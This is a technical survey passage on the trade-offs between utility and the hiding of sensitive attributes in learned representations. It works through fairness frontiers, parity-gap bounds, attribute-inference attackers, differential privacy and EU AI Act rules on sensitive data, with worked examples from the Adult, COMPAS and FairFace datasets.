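| 0% | 91% | 64% | 19% |
| 1% | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 5% | 99% | 84% | 39% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 49% |

As in the earlier example, the first percentage point of leakage is worth the most.

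The proof replaces the search over encoders with a search over matrices. Let φ(x) be a list of whitened features, possibly infinitely long, from which y and s can be computed linearly. Let V be the covariance matrix of the best guesses of these features from z. Then

u_y = c_yᵀVc_y and u_s = c_sᵀVc_s.

The guesses can explain between none and all of the variance in any direction, so the eigenvalues of V lie between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues allow every matrix with this property, even if no encoder produces it. This semidefinite relaxation enlarges the set of candidates so that the problem becomes convex and can be solved exactly. Since the larger set includes every real encoder, no encoder can do better than the optimum over that set.

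For a given weight on leakage, the best V keeps the single eigenvector of the earlier matrix B with a negative eigenvalue. The limit is therefore the same as the frontier for linear encoders facing linear attackers. Nonlinear encoders cannot improve on it against attackers of every kind.

If the features are Gaussian, an encoder that outputs z = g·φ(x), the component along this eigenvector g, reaches the limit. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so z contains no information about the features' components in other directions. The best guess of every feature is then linear in z, so a nonlinear attacker does no better than a linear one.

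The limit can be unattainable for other distributions. Suppose the two inputs in the example are independent and each equal to 1 or −1. To keep 90% of the variance of y at 10% leakage, z would have to determine x₁ + 3x₂ exactly. But this sum has a different value for each of the four combinations of inputs, so an attacker could recover x₁, which is s. No encoder can therefore keep 90% of the variance at 10% leakage.

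### Four encoders on census and law school records

Zhao and colleagues compared these limits with four kinds of representation: the output of a simple regression model, a learned linear encoding, the hidden layer of a neural network, and the same network trained against an attacker. They used the Adult data and the Law School data, which covers 1,823 students and has undergraduate grade average as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. The figures are in bits for Adult and are explained variances for Law School.

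| Representation | Adult utility | Adult leakage | Law School utility | Law School leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Linear | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Network trained against an attacker | 0.202 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Highest utility at zero leakage | 0.628 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Lowest leakage at full utility | about 0.80 | 0.037 | about 0.041 | 0.007 |

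On Adult, all four representations leak more than the income label itself would, and none comes close to the utility ceiling of 0.628 bits. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four are strictly suboptimal. This follows if x determines y, because an encoder could then output the income label, which would keep all 0.80 bits of utility and leak only 0.037 bits.

But census records don't fully determine income. The classifier that Sadeghi and colleagues trained on the raw Adult records was right 85.0% of the time. If no classifier can have an error rate below 15%, the records x lack at least 0.30 bits of information about income, because the uncertainty left about a yes-or-no target, in bits, is at least twice the lowest possible error rate. This missing information would account for at least half of the 0.59 bits by which the neural network falls short of full utility. It could account for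 the whole shortfall, since a 15% error rate is compatible with up to 0.61 missing bits. The table therefore shows that the adversarial network leaks less than the ordinary one for a small loss of utility, but not that a much better encoder exists.

Zhao and colleagues describe Δ H(s) as an additional loss of information when x is noisy, but the full amount can't always be added to what is already missing. If x contained nothing about income, all 0.80 bits would already be missing, and hiding gender couldn't remove another 0.18.

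For regression, their appendix handles noise exactly by replacing y and s in the formulas with the best possible predictions of each from x. This lowers the ceiling on utility. It can also make the trade-off steeper, because the two predictions may be more strongly correlated than y and s are. In the extreme case, both predictions are linear functions of the same test score, so their correlation is 1 or −1 and hiding s removes everything the encoder could have kept about y.

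In the Law School data, gender and grades are only weakly correlated (ρ² is about 0.03), so with perfectly informative inputs, hiding gender would mean giving up about 3% of the variance in grades. The neural network explains just over half of the variance in grades. Its inputs include an admission test score, family income and whether the person studies full-time. These can't determine someone's grades, so much of the variance the network leaves unexplained is probably noise as well.

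### Estimating the limit when labels are noisy

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates a limit that includes this noise. A soft label is the probability p that y = 1 for a given record. The most accurate classifier predicts y = 1 when p is at least one half, and its error rate is the average over records of the smaller of p and 1 − p. The estimate needs only the soft labels and each record's group, not the features or a trained classifier.

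Demographic parity requires the same share of yes answers in both groups. The most accurate classifier with a limited gap between these shares uses a different threshold for each group:

½ + λ/(2π₁) for the group with more yes answers, and ½ − λ/(2π₀) for the other,

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the Adult data, λ = 0.1 would mean thresholds of about 57% for men and 35% for women. Sharma and colleagues estimate the thresholds from one part of the soft labels and compute the error and the gap from the other part. They then search over λ by bisection to trace the frontier.

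This limit also applies to representations. If z is independent of s, every classifier that uses only z satisfies demographic parity, so its accuracy cannot exceed the limit. A representation can reach the limit, because the yes-or-no predictions of the best classifier that satisfies demographic parity are a representation independent of s.

For Adult, the soft labels came from a logistic regression. The estimated minimum error, averaged over five runs, was below the errors of three existing fairness methods. A fourth method, MIFPO, reported lower errors, but it computes a different lower bound that real classifiers may be unable to reach. Several methods also exceeded the estimated minimum error when they had no fairness requirement, so some of their distance from the frontier is not caused by hiding s.

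The estimate is only as accurate as the soft labels. The true error limit is lower if a better model could predict income more confidently than logistic regression, and higher if the logistic regression is overconfident.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* reports better results for existing methods. It compared them with an estimated frontier on Adult and three other datasets about criminal justice, credit and schooling, and found that the best methods were effective at reducing the avoidable part. Missing values raised the unavoidable part and made the same methods much less effective.

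A limited sample also causes loss. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) bound how far even the best estimation method can be from the frontier when it has a finite number of records. The loss can fall unequally on the groups, and they work out how many records to collect from each.

### Frontiers with and without the limits of the input

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) defines two frontiers. On the data-space frontier, the encoder has to compute z from x. On the label-space frontier, z may depend on y and s directly, so the only limit is the relation between y and s. Zhao and colleagues assume that x determines both y and s, so their corner values belong to the label-space frontier. The distance between the frontiers is the loss due to information missing from x.

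Their method, U-FaTE, estimates both frontiers. A neural network extracts features from the images, and a final layer maps them to z. Solving an eigenvalue problem gives the final layer. The problem is like the one for Dep, the dependence measure Sadeghi and colleagues introduced for their kernel encoders. Training alternates between solving this problem and taking a gradient step on the feature extractor. A classifier then predicts y from z, and the procedure repeats for many values of λ. For the label-space frontier, the network also receives y and s as inputs.

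FairFace is a set of photographs labelled by race, sex and age. The task was to predict sex, with race as the sensitive attribute. When the methods aimed at demographic parity, adversarial training reached 92.5% accuracy with a gap of 6.1 percentage points between groups. The data-space estimate was 94.4% with a gap of 3.1 points, and the label-space estimate was 100% with almost the same gap. A perfect classifier still has a gap because the share of women differs slightly between the racial groups in the data.

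On the CelebA photographs and the Washington census records, the frontiers were much further apart. For measures that compare people with the same y, they differed by about 20 percentage points of accuracy under a weak fairness requirement and about 40 under a strict one. If the estimates are right, most of that loss is unavoidable for any encoder that has only these inputs. For demographic parity, the kernel encoders based on Dep came closest to the data-space frontier but didn't cover all of it.

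Dehdashtian and colleagues also placed over 1,000 pre-trained image models on the plane. More than 900 were trained on labelled images, and over 100 were CLIP models, which match images to text descriptions and were used without further training. When the task was to recognise high cheekbones in CelebA, the CLIP models were far from the frontier. The best of the other models reached it only where unfairness was high, with demographic parity gaps of more than 20 points.

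On FairFace, some models lay beyond the estimated data-space frontier. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the additional images those models had learned from. More images can help a model learn a better encoder, but they cannot add information to the photograph it encodes, so a model beyond the curve suggests that the estimate was below the true frontier. This is plausible because U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and Dehdashtian and colleagues say its estimates are likely to be suboptimal.

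The frontier that U-FaTE estimates could also err in the other direction and look better than any method could achieve on new data. U-FaTE uses all the available records both to train the encoder and to measure its results, and a network can fit chance patterns in those records.

### Hiding only what the target does not explain

The loss can disappear if the designer changes the requirement. Separation, also called equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions, requires predictions to be independent of s among people with the same y. A perfect predictor satisfies it, so its label-space frontier was almost flat at 100% accuracy on CelebA and the census records. Any unavoidable loss under separation therefore comes from information missing from the input.

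Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures the violation of separation by I(ŷ; s | y), where ŷ is the prediction, and utility by I(ŷ; y). As with random encoders, the frontier for random predictors never curves inward, so each further equal reduction in the violation requires giving up at least as much utility as the one before.

Xu also shows when a trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that x is independent of s among people with the same y, and that every value of y occurs in both groups. Then a predictor that satisfies separation has no more utility than the best predictor that ignores s, so any improvement from using s requires violating separation.

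An example with the Adult income shares shows why. Suppose x is a test that 80% of high earners and 20% of other people pass, regardless of gender. Predicting "high earner" for everyone who passes is right 80% of the time and satisfies separation. But a man who passes has a 64% chance of being a high earner, and a woman who passes has only a 34% chance, because a smaller share of women have high incomes. The most accurate predictor therefore predicts "high earner" only for men who pass. It is right 82.8% of the time, but it identifies 80% of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women.

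In Xu's experiments on the actual Adult data, utility rose above the level reached from x alone only when the violation was positive. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it. The theorem requires the other columns to be independent of gender among people with the same income, and they are not, because the relationship column identifies husbands and wives at every income level.

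## What the trade-off means for fairness

If z is independent of s, every prediction that uses only z satisfies demographic parity. Suppose a lender approves a share h(z) of the applicants with representation z. The approval rate for women is the average of h(z) over the women's representations, and the rate for men is the average over the men's. Independence means that z has the same distribution in both groups, so the two averages are equal. This holds for any h, even one the lender chose to discriminate. In the setting Zemel and colleagues described, where an impartial party builds the encoder, a vendor such as the lender therefore needs no supervision to ensure demographic parity.

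The guarantee holds only if the lender uses z alone. A lender who combines z with the relationship column can tell most husbands from wives again. The guarantee also covers only the attribute the designer chose. If half of each gender is young, and z is 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else, then z is independent of gender. A lender who approves only people with z = 1 satisfies parity between men and women but rejects every older woman.

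### From a leakage limit to a parity gap

Few encoders achieve full independence, so the designer needs to know how large a parity gap a small leakage allows. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, bound it by D, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of z. D is the largest difference, over all sets of z values, between the groups' probabilities of falling in the set. A binary classifier gives a positive prediction for some set of z values, so its parity gap cannot exceed D, and a vendor who picks the worst set produces a gap equal to D.

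An attacker can use the same set to guess gender. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of men and the share of women it identifies correctly, is (1 + D)/2, and no attacker does better. If the best balanced accuracy is 55%, no classifier that uses z can have a gap above 10 points.

Some other measures of leakage also bound the gap. Let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' shares of the population, and let q be the share of the variance of s that the best attacker of any form explains. No function of z can have a squared correlation with s above q. For a yes-or-no prediction, the squared correlation is the squared gap times π₀π₁, divided by the variance of the prediction. That variance is at most ¼, so the gap is at most ½√(q/(π₀π₁)). Pinsker's inequality gives a similar bound for mutual information. The table uses the group sizes in the Adult data, 67.3% men and 32.7% women.

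| Measure of leakage | Largest possible parity gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance D | D | 0.1 allows 10 points |
| Share q of the variance of s, best attacker of any form | ½√(q/(π₀π₁)) | 1% allows 10.7 points |
| Mutual information of I bits | √(0.35 I/(π₀π₁)) | 0.01 bits allow 12.5 points |
| Share of the variance of s, best linear attacker | no bound | 0% can allow 80 points |

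The last row uses the earlier example, in which z averages zero for both groups but its sign usually reveals gender. A classifier that accepts anyone with a positive z accepts 90% of men and 10% of women. Linear erasure equalises the groups' average scores from a linear predictor, but not the share of each group that scores above a threshold.

Because the bounds contain square roots, guaranteeing a small gap requires a very strict limit. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points on the Adult data, the designer must keep the best attacker from explaining more than 0.22% of the variance of gender. A limit of 10% would allow a gap of up to 34 points. These are worst cases, and a vendor who only wants to predict income will often produce a smaller gap.

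### Results on the Adult and German data

Sadeghi and colleagues tested their encoders on the Adult data and on the 1,000 German credit records. The task on the German data is to classify a person's credit as good or bad while hiding their age. They froze each encoder, then trained a logistic regression to predict the target and a two-layer neural network to try to recover the sensitive attribute. The table gives the accuracies for their linear encoder and two earlier methods.

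| Representation | Adult income | Adult gender | German credit | German age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 85.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | 82.3% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL (Roy and Boddeti) | 84.6% | 65.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Linear encoder | 84.1% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 80.9% |

On both datasets, the attacker did no better against the linear encoder than it would have by always guessing the more common group, which is right 67.4% of the time for gender and 81.0% for age.

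Sadeghi and colleagues score each method by the absolute difference between the attacker's accuracy and the majority rate, and their linear encoder scores best. This metric penalizes MaxEnt-ARL on Adult because its attacker's accuracy was 1.9 points below the majority rate. That low accuracy isn't evidence of more leakage, since the attacker would have done better by ignoring z, and MaxEnt-ARL also predicted income slightly more accurately. The linear encoder's advantage is clearer on the German data, where it predicted credit about four points more accurately than either of the other two methods, although the dataset is small.

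### Why the majority rate is a weak yardstick

An attacker at the majority rate can coexist with a large parity gap. Suppose the representation is simply the true income label. With the high-income rates given earlier, 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, 10,000 people divide as follows:

| | Men | Women | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2,086 | 370 | man |
| Low income | 4,644 | 2,900 | man |

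Men are the majority at both income levels, so the attacker guesses "man" for everyone and is right 67.3% of the time, the same accuracy it would have without z. Yet a lender who approves everyone with a high income has a parity gap of 19.7 points.

The gap can be even larger. If z is "yes" for every woman and for 48.6% of men, the people with a "yes" are half men and half women. Always guessing "man" is still as good as any other strategy, but the gap is 51 points. For the German age groups, split 81 to 19, the same construction gives a gap of 77 points. The measure works properly only when the groups are equal in size.

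We can't infer the parity gap of Sadeghi and colleagues' linear encoder from the accuracy of its income predictions either. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on Adult with different weights on an attacker. One had the same accuracy as the linear encoder, 84.1%, and a parity gap of 19.0 points. Another had an accuracy of 83.4% and a gap of 3.2 points. The published table for the linear encoder gives only accuracies, so its gap could be similar to either of these.

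Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. An attacker given the income label can guess "man" for high earners and "woman" for everyone else, which identifies 31.0% of men and 88.7% of women. The balanced accuracy is the average of these, 59.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference of 9.9 points is half the parity gap.

### The errors that parity forces

When the groups' true rates differ, equal approval rates require mistakes, so demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, such as the income label itself when the task is to predict income. This is the main objection to parity as a criterion.

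Zhao and Gordon prove a lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for the same share r of men and women. Since 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, its error rate is at least |0.310 − r| for men and |r − 0.113| for women. These two error rates add up to at least 0.197 for any r, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. If the designer allows the predicted shares to differ between the groups, the minimum sum falls by the size of the difference.

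The bound does not determine which group the errors fall on. They can all fall on men, as rejections of high earners (r = 0.113), or all on women, as approvals of low earners (r = 0.310). The first choice gives an overall error of 13.3% and the second 6.4%, so a designer who looks only at overall accuracy would put the errors on women, the smaller group. A mistaken approval may help someone who applies for a job but hurt someone who takes out a loan they cannot repay.

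In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset, both groups' errors were well above this minimum even without an attacker. The group error rates below are calculated from the sums and differences they report.

| Weight on the attacker | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 points |
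| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

Most of the gap disappeared while accuracy fell by less than one point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then increased error by 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points, so the largest weight was a poor choice. The difference between the men's and women's error rates stayed near 11 points throughout. Zhao and Gordon prove that independent representations make the two groups' error rates similar if the data contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. They attribute the persistent difference on Adult to violations of these two conditions.

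### Equalized odds as an alternative

Equalized odds, the separation requirement described earlier, allows a perfect predictor. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) builds this requirement into the encoder by training two attackers, one on the people with y = 1 and one on the people with y = 0. If z has the same distribution for men and women within each of these groups, every classifier that uses only z satisfies equalized odds.

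Such a classifier can still have a parity gap, but a limited one. Let t be the share of high earners it approves and f the share of other people it approves. Under equalized odds, both shares are the same for men and women. A group in which a share p has high incomes then has an approval rate of tp + f(1 − p), so on the Adult data the parity gap is

|t − f| × 19.7 points.

The gap is never larger than the one in the true labels. For example, it is 10.4 points when t = 60% and f = 7%. The formula also shows why a classifier cannot satisfy both criteria when the groups' rates differ, unless t equals f. A classifier with t equal to f is useless because it approves high earners and other people equally often.

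Equalized odds doesn't make the groups' overall error rates equal either. They differ by 19.7 points times the difference between f and 1 − t, or 6.5 points in the example. Zhao, Coston and colleagues therefore also train the predictor with equal weight on the error rates among people with y = 1 and people with y = 0. On Adult, this reduced the difference in overall error rates from about 12 points to almost zero at the highest setting. It also lowered accuracy considerably, because the error rate among the 24.6% of people with high incomes counted as much as the rate among everyone else.

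The method did better on the COMPAS data, which contains records of criminal defendants. The target is whether a defendant reoffends within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race. Because 46.7% of the defendants reoffended, the equal weighting changed little. All the fairness methods lost accuracy as the weight on the attackers rose, but this method lost the least.

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, do not use attackers. They maximise I(y; z) subject to I(z; s | y) = 0, which is equalized odds, and a limit on how much z may reveal about x. They also set a limit, ε, on how far any single value of z can shift the probabilities of s. When ε is small, the problem is approximately quadratic, and the singular vectors of a matrix give a good encoder. If s has two values, this encoder is the best one for the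 approximate problem.

The method assumes that x and s are related only through y. Under this assumption, any z computed from x alone satisfies equalized odds, so only the limit ε restricts the encoder. The Adult data violate the assumption because of the relationship column. The method also preserves little utility when ε is small. In the paper's numerical example, the approximation at ε = 0.05 keeps about 2% of the information in the target.

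A companion paper by the same three researchers, *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025), drops equalized odds and keeps the limit on each value of z as an approximate form of demographic parity. For a yes-or-no attribute, this limit keeps the parity gap at or below ½ε/√(π₀π₁). With the group sizes in the Adult dataset, ε = 0.05 allows a gap of at most 5.3 percentage points.

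The choice between equalized odds and demographic parity depends partly on whether the designer trusts the labels y. Equalized odds assumes that y is correct. If y records past hiring decisions by managers who favoured men, a perfect predictor of y satisfies equalized odds and repeats those decisions. Demographic parity does not use y, so bias in the labels does not affect whether a predictor satisfies it. However, it also ignores real differences between groups that may be relevant to the decision. Measuring leakage cannot settle the choice, which depends on what the labels mean and what the decision is for.

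### Training requires the sensitive labels

Fitting an encoder to hide gender requires gender labels, although using it afterwards does not. The covariance vector c_s, the attacker and the parity gap all depend on knowing s for the training records. Organisations often don't have these labels or aren't allowed to use them. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2021) gives the example of consumer lending in the United States, where the law prevents developers from using racial identifiers in credit models.

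Their method lets a developer train with the sensitive labels while limiting what the finished model reveals about them. It trains a classifier under fairness constraints and adjusts a multiplier for each constraint, much as Song and colleagues did for encoders. It uses the sensitive labels in the model's gradient step and in the multiplier updates. In both, it clips each person's contribution to a fixed maximum and adds random noise.

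The result is differential privacy for the sensitive attribute. Changing one person's sensitive attribute can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the limit above. The other columns and the target do not have this protection.

Smaller groups require more noise. In the multiplier update, the noise's standard deviation is proportional to the clipping limit divided by one less than the size of the smallest group. If that group has 101 people, the update needs 100 times as much noise as it would with 10,001. Lowering the clipping limit reduces the noise but distorts the constraint. Longer training cannot compensate for this distortion, because each pass through the data uses up some of the privacy budget. Tran and colleagues report an excellent balance of accuracy, fairness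 and privacy on selected benchmarks.

### European law on sensitive labels

European data protection law defines special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not among them, so a designer needs a special exception to hide ethnicity but not to hide gender or age in datasets like Adult or German. The ordinary rules on personal data still apply to gender and age.

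Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk AI systems. An amendment of 8 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. To show why the extension was necessary, the amendment gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from getting services. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's cross-references to Article 10(5) now point to a new Article 4a.

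The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows organisations to use special-category data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must secure the data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed them. It may not pass them to other parties or let others access them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article permits but does not require this work for the organisations that the amendment added.

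In January 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

These conditions fit an arrangement where one party builds the encoder and passes on only z, since the vendor never needs the sensitive labels. But they make later checks harder, because the vendor cannot measure its classifier's parity gap without the labels, and the builder may have deleted them by the time the population changes. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would also keep the labels from an outside auditor, so the audit would have to run on the organisation's own systems.

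### Who sets the limit

Sadeghi and colleagues describe α as user-defined, but the mathematics does not determine who that user should be. A company that loses money with every point of accuracy it gives up has a reason to choose a loose limit. A regulator, or a contract between the encoder's builder and its customers, can set the limit instead and leave the training method to the company.

A weight is harder for an outsider to set because its effect depends on the data, the units and the training. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, a weight of 1 left a parity gap of 11.3 points and a weight of 5 left a gap of 3.2 points. An auditor who knew only the weight could not have predicted either gap, and so could confirm that the company had used the weight but not that the result was acceptable.

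When the limit is stated, an auditor can test directly whether a classifier meets it. Suppose the classifier's parity gap must not exceed 5 points and it approves about 20% of applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is about 2.9 points, so the classifier passes if the measured gap is at most 2.1 points. With 10,000 of each, it passes if the gap is at most 4.1 points. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's weights or training code.

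A limit on z itself covers every future classifier, but checking it requires a strong attacker. It also has to use the right measure. If the limit only required the attacker to do no better than the majority rate, a z consisting of just the true income label would pass. A limit of 52.5% on the best attacker's balanced accuracy would reject that z, and would keep the parity gap of every classifier that uses only z to at most 5 points.

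## What the trade-off means for privacy

A phone app might run an encoder on the user's device and send only the representation z to a server, which predicts the target from it. The company that runs the server, or a thief who copies its database, can try to infer an attribute s that the user never agreed to share. The attacker needs access to the encoder and a set of records for which it already knows s. It encodes those records, trains a model to predict s from z, and applies the model to everyone else's z. It can also keep z and try again years later with a stronger model.

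### Protecting a record and protecting an attribute

Differential privacy usually limits what an output reveals about any one person's record. Adding or removing the record can change the probability of any result only slightly, so a hospital can publish a model without revealing whether a given patient was in the training data. But the model can still learn that people listed as husbands are almost always men, and anyone can apply that pattern to a new record. An encoder trained with differential privacy can therefore leak gender. Conversely, an encoder that hides gender may reveal age, or let an attacker recognise the same person in two databases.

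Local differential privacy is closer to what the app's user needs. Each person randomises their own data before sending it, so that for any two records, the probabilities of the same output differ by at most a factor r. An attacker who sees only the output can then predict any yes-or-no attribute with a balanced accuracy of at most r/(r + 1). Keeping that below 55% requires r to be at most 1.22. The same limit applies to the target, so a predictor of income could not exceed 55% either. Hiding only one attribute keeps the target predictable but leaves the other attributes without this protection.

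### A limit for every output

Mutual information and explained variance are averages over people, so both can be low even when some people are fully exposed. Suppose an encoder sends the true gender of one person in a hundred, chosen at random, and a blank for the rest. If the genders are equally common, z carries only 0.01 bits about gender and explains 1% of its variance, but an attacker can tell the gender of that one person in a hundred with certainty.

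A point-wise limit, mentioned earlier as a fairness constraint, prevents this because it applies to each possible output separately. With the chi-squared distance and a limit of ε, the probability of a yes given any output can differ from p, the overall share of yeses, by at most ε√(p(1 − p)). On the Adult data, ε = 0.05 keeps the probability that a person is a woman between 30.4% and 35.0% for every output.

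Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints*, give each output its own limit. In their example, a hospital releases a report that reads "healthy", "low risk", "high risk" or "critical", and the last two must reveal less about the patient's exact diagnosis than the first two. For small limits, and when the matrix of probabilities of s given x is invertible, the highest utility is approximately

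½ ε₁ε₂σ²,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two loosest limits and σ depends only on the data. The encoder that achieves it uses two outputs. If ε₁ is twice ε₂, the output with the looser limit shifts the attacker's probabilities twice as far but occurs half as often, so that the shifts cancel on average.

If the limits on "high risk" and "critical" are stricter than those on the other two categories, the optimal encoder meets the stricter limits by never issuing those two reports. A hospital that needs all four categories would have to add a requirement that each one occurs.

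### How often an attacker must be wrong

Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, guarantee a minimum error rate for every attacker, however complex. Let H be the uncertainty about a yes-or-no attribute that remains once z is known, in bits. Any attacker who relies on z alone is wrong with probability at least

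H / (2 log₂(6/H)).

The bound is loose. If z completely hides an evenly split attribute, H is 1 and the formula guarantees that the attacker's error rate is at least 19%, although the true rate is 50%. At H = 0.5 it guarantees 7%, while the exact form of Fano's inequality, on which the formula is based, gives 11%. The guarantee fails if the attacker has other information about s, such as a first name.

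In their experiments, Zhao, Chi and colleagues replaced H with the log loss of the attacker they had trained. That loss is often above H, so the resulting guarantee may overstate how many errors a better attacker would make.

They also bound the cost in utility. Let A be the largest difference between the two groups in how often any attacker guesses "yes", and let d² be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions of y, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. If A is at most d², the two groups' error rates on the task add up to at least

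½(d − √A)².

On the Adult income shares, d² is 0.043, so under the newer bound, hiding gender completely forces the error rates to add up to at least 2.2%. Zhao and Gordon's bound, described earlier, gives 19.7% for the same case and is always at least twice as strong for a yes-or-no target. The newer bound shows that there is a conflict but greatly understates its size.

The experiments used the Adult data and UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs of faces. Adversarial encoders had the best trade-offs. The two differentially private methods either lost much of their accuracy or added too little noise to hide the attribute. The 55% example would suggest this result, but the comparison was uneven because only the adversarial encoders had been trained to hide the attribute being attacked.

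### Adding noise to hide an attribute

Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, train an encoder that outputs a mean and a covariance for each record and then draws z at random from that normal distribution, in use as well as in training. The noise that earlier closed the duality gap serves here to limit what an attacker can learn. Training minimises

task loss + λ I(z; s) + κ I(ŷ; s),

where ŷ is the prediction. The middle term limits what z reveals, and the last one reduces the parity gap. Because each z comes from a known normal distribution, the method can estimate I(z; s) from a batch of records without training an attacker.

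If s is an evenly split yes-or-no attribute and z carries I bits about it, no attacker's accuracy can exceed

½(1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²)).

This bound is 72% at 0.1 bits, 57% at 0.01 bits and 52% at 0.001 bits. For an attribute with k equally common values, the bound is (I + 1)/log₂ k, which is much weaker. With 22 possible identities, it allows an accuracy of 22% even when z reveals nothing, though a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time.

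Zheng and Li attacked each encoder in two ways. The basic attack trains a network to predict s from z. The other, called de-censoring, trains a separate encoder to reveal s, learns to convert z into that encoder's output, and then predicts s from the result. The table gives the results of the more successful attack. The task was to predict age for the photographs and tweets, and the presence of other illnesses, measured by the Charlson Index, for the health records.

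| Data and hidden attribute | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, InfoCensor | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, InfoCensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, gender | 54.1% | 54.5% | 82.6% | 78.7% | 61.4% |
| Photographs, race | 54.1% | 54.1% | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.2% |
| Health records, age | 83.1% | 82.0% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 21.0% |
| Tweets, gender | 87.6% | 85.2% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 68.4% |
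| Tweets, identity | 87.6% | 85.7% | 47.1% | 36.6% | 26.6% |

On the photographs, the noise removed much of the leakage without hurting task performance, but the protection is partial. If the genders are evenly split, an attacker's 61.4% accuracy means that z carries at least 0.026 bits about gender. On the tweets, an attacker could still predict gender fairly well, and task performance fell by more than two points. The bound applies to the true value of I(z; s), but training controls only an estimate of it.

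### The case against hiding attributes one by one

All these methods protect an attribute that the designer has chosen. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, ask whether a representation could serve its task and reveal nothing else. The principle of least privilege comes from computer security, where it means giving each program only the access it needs. Several earlier papers had suggested least privilege as a goal for representations without defining it.

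Some leakage is unavoidable, because the label itself is informative. In LFWA+, a set of labelled photographs of faces, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so anyone who learns the label also learns something about gender. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and subtract it. What counts against the encoder is the attacker's gain from seeing z as well as y:

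gain = log₂(best accuracy on s from z and y / best accuracy on s from y alone).

An encoder satisfies the principle at level γ if the gain is at most γ for every attribute of the record, including attributes that are partly random. Utility, which has the same form, is the logarithm of the ratio of the best accuracy in predicting y from z to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

The theorem assumes finitely many possible records and labels, and that every label has a nonzero probability of being correct for every record. Under these assumptions, utility cannot exceed γ, whatever the encoder or training method. If z makes predictions of y 1.8 times as accurate, then for some attribute, an attacker who has z is at least 1.8 times as accurate as one who has only y.

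Here is a small example of such an attribute. Suppose x records only whether a person's teeth are visible, which is true of half the people, and the label "smiling" agrees with x 90% of the time. The encoder outputs z = x, which raises accuracy on the label from 50% to 90%, a utility of 0.85. Let s be 10 for everyone whose label disagrees with x, and a random whole number from 1 to 9 for everyone else. Given the label alone, all ten values are equally likely, so the attacker is right 10% of the time. Given z as well, the attacker can tell whether the label disagrees with x. It is then right every time for the 10% of people whose label disagrees and one time in nine for the others, or 20% overall. This doubles the attacker's accuracy, a gain of 1.

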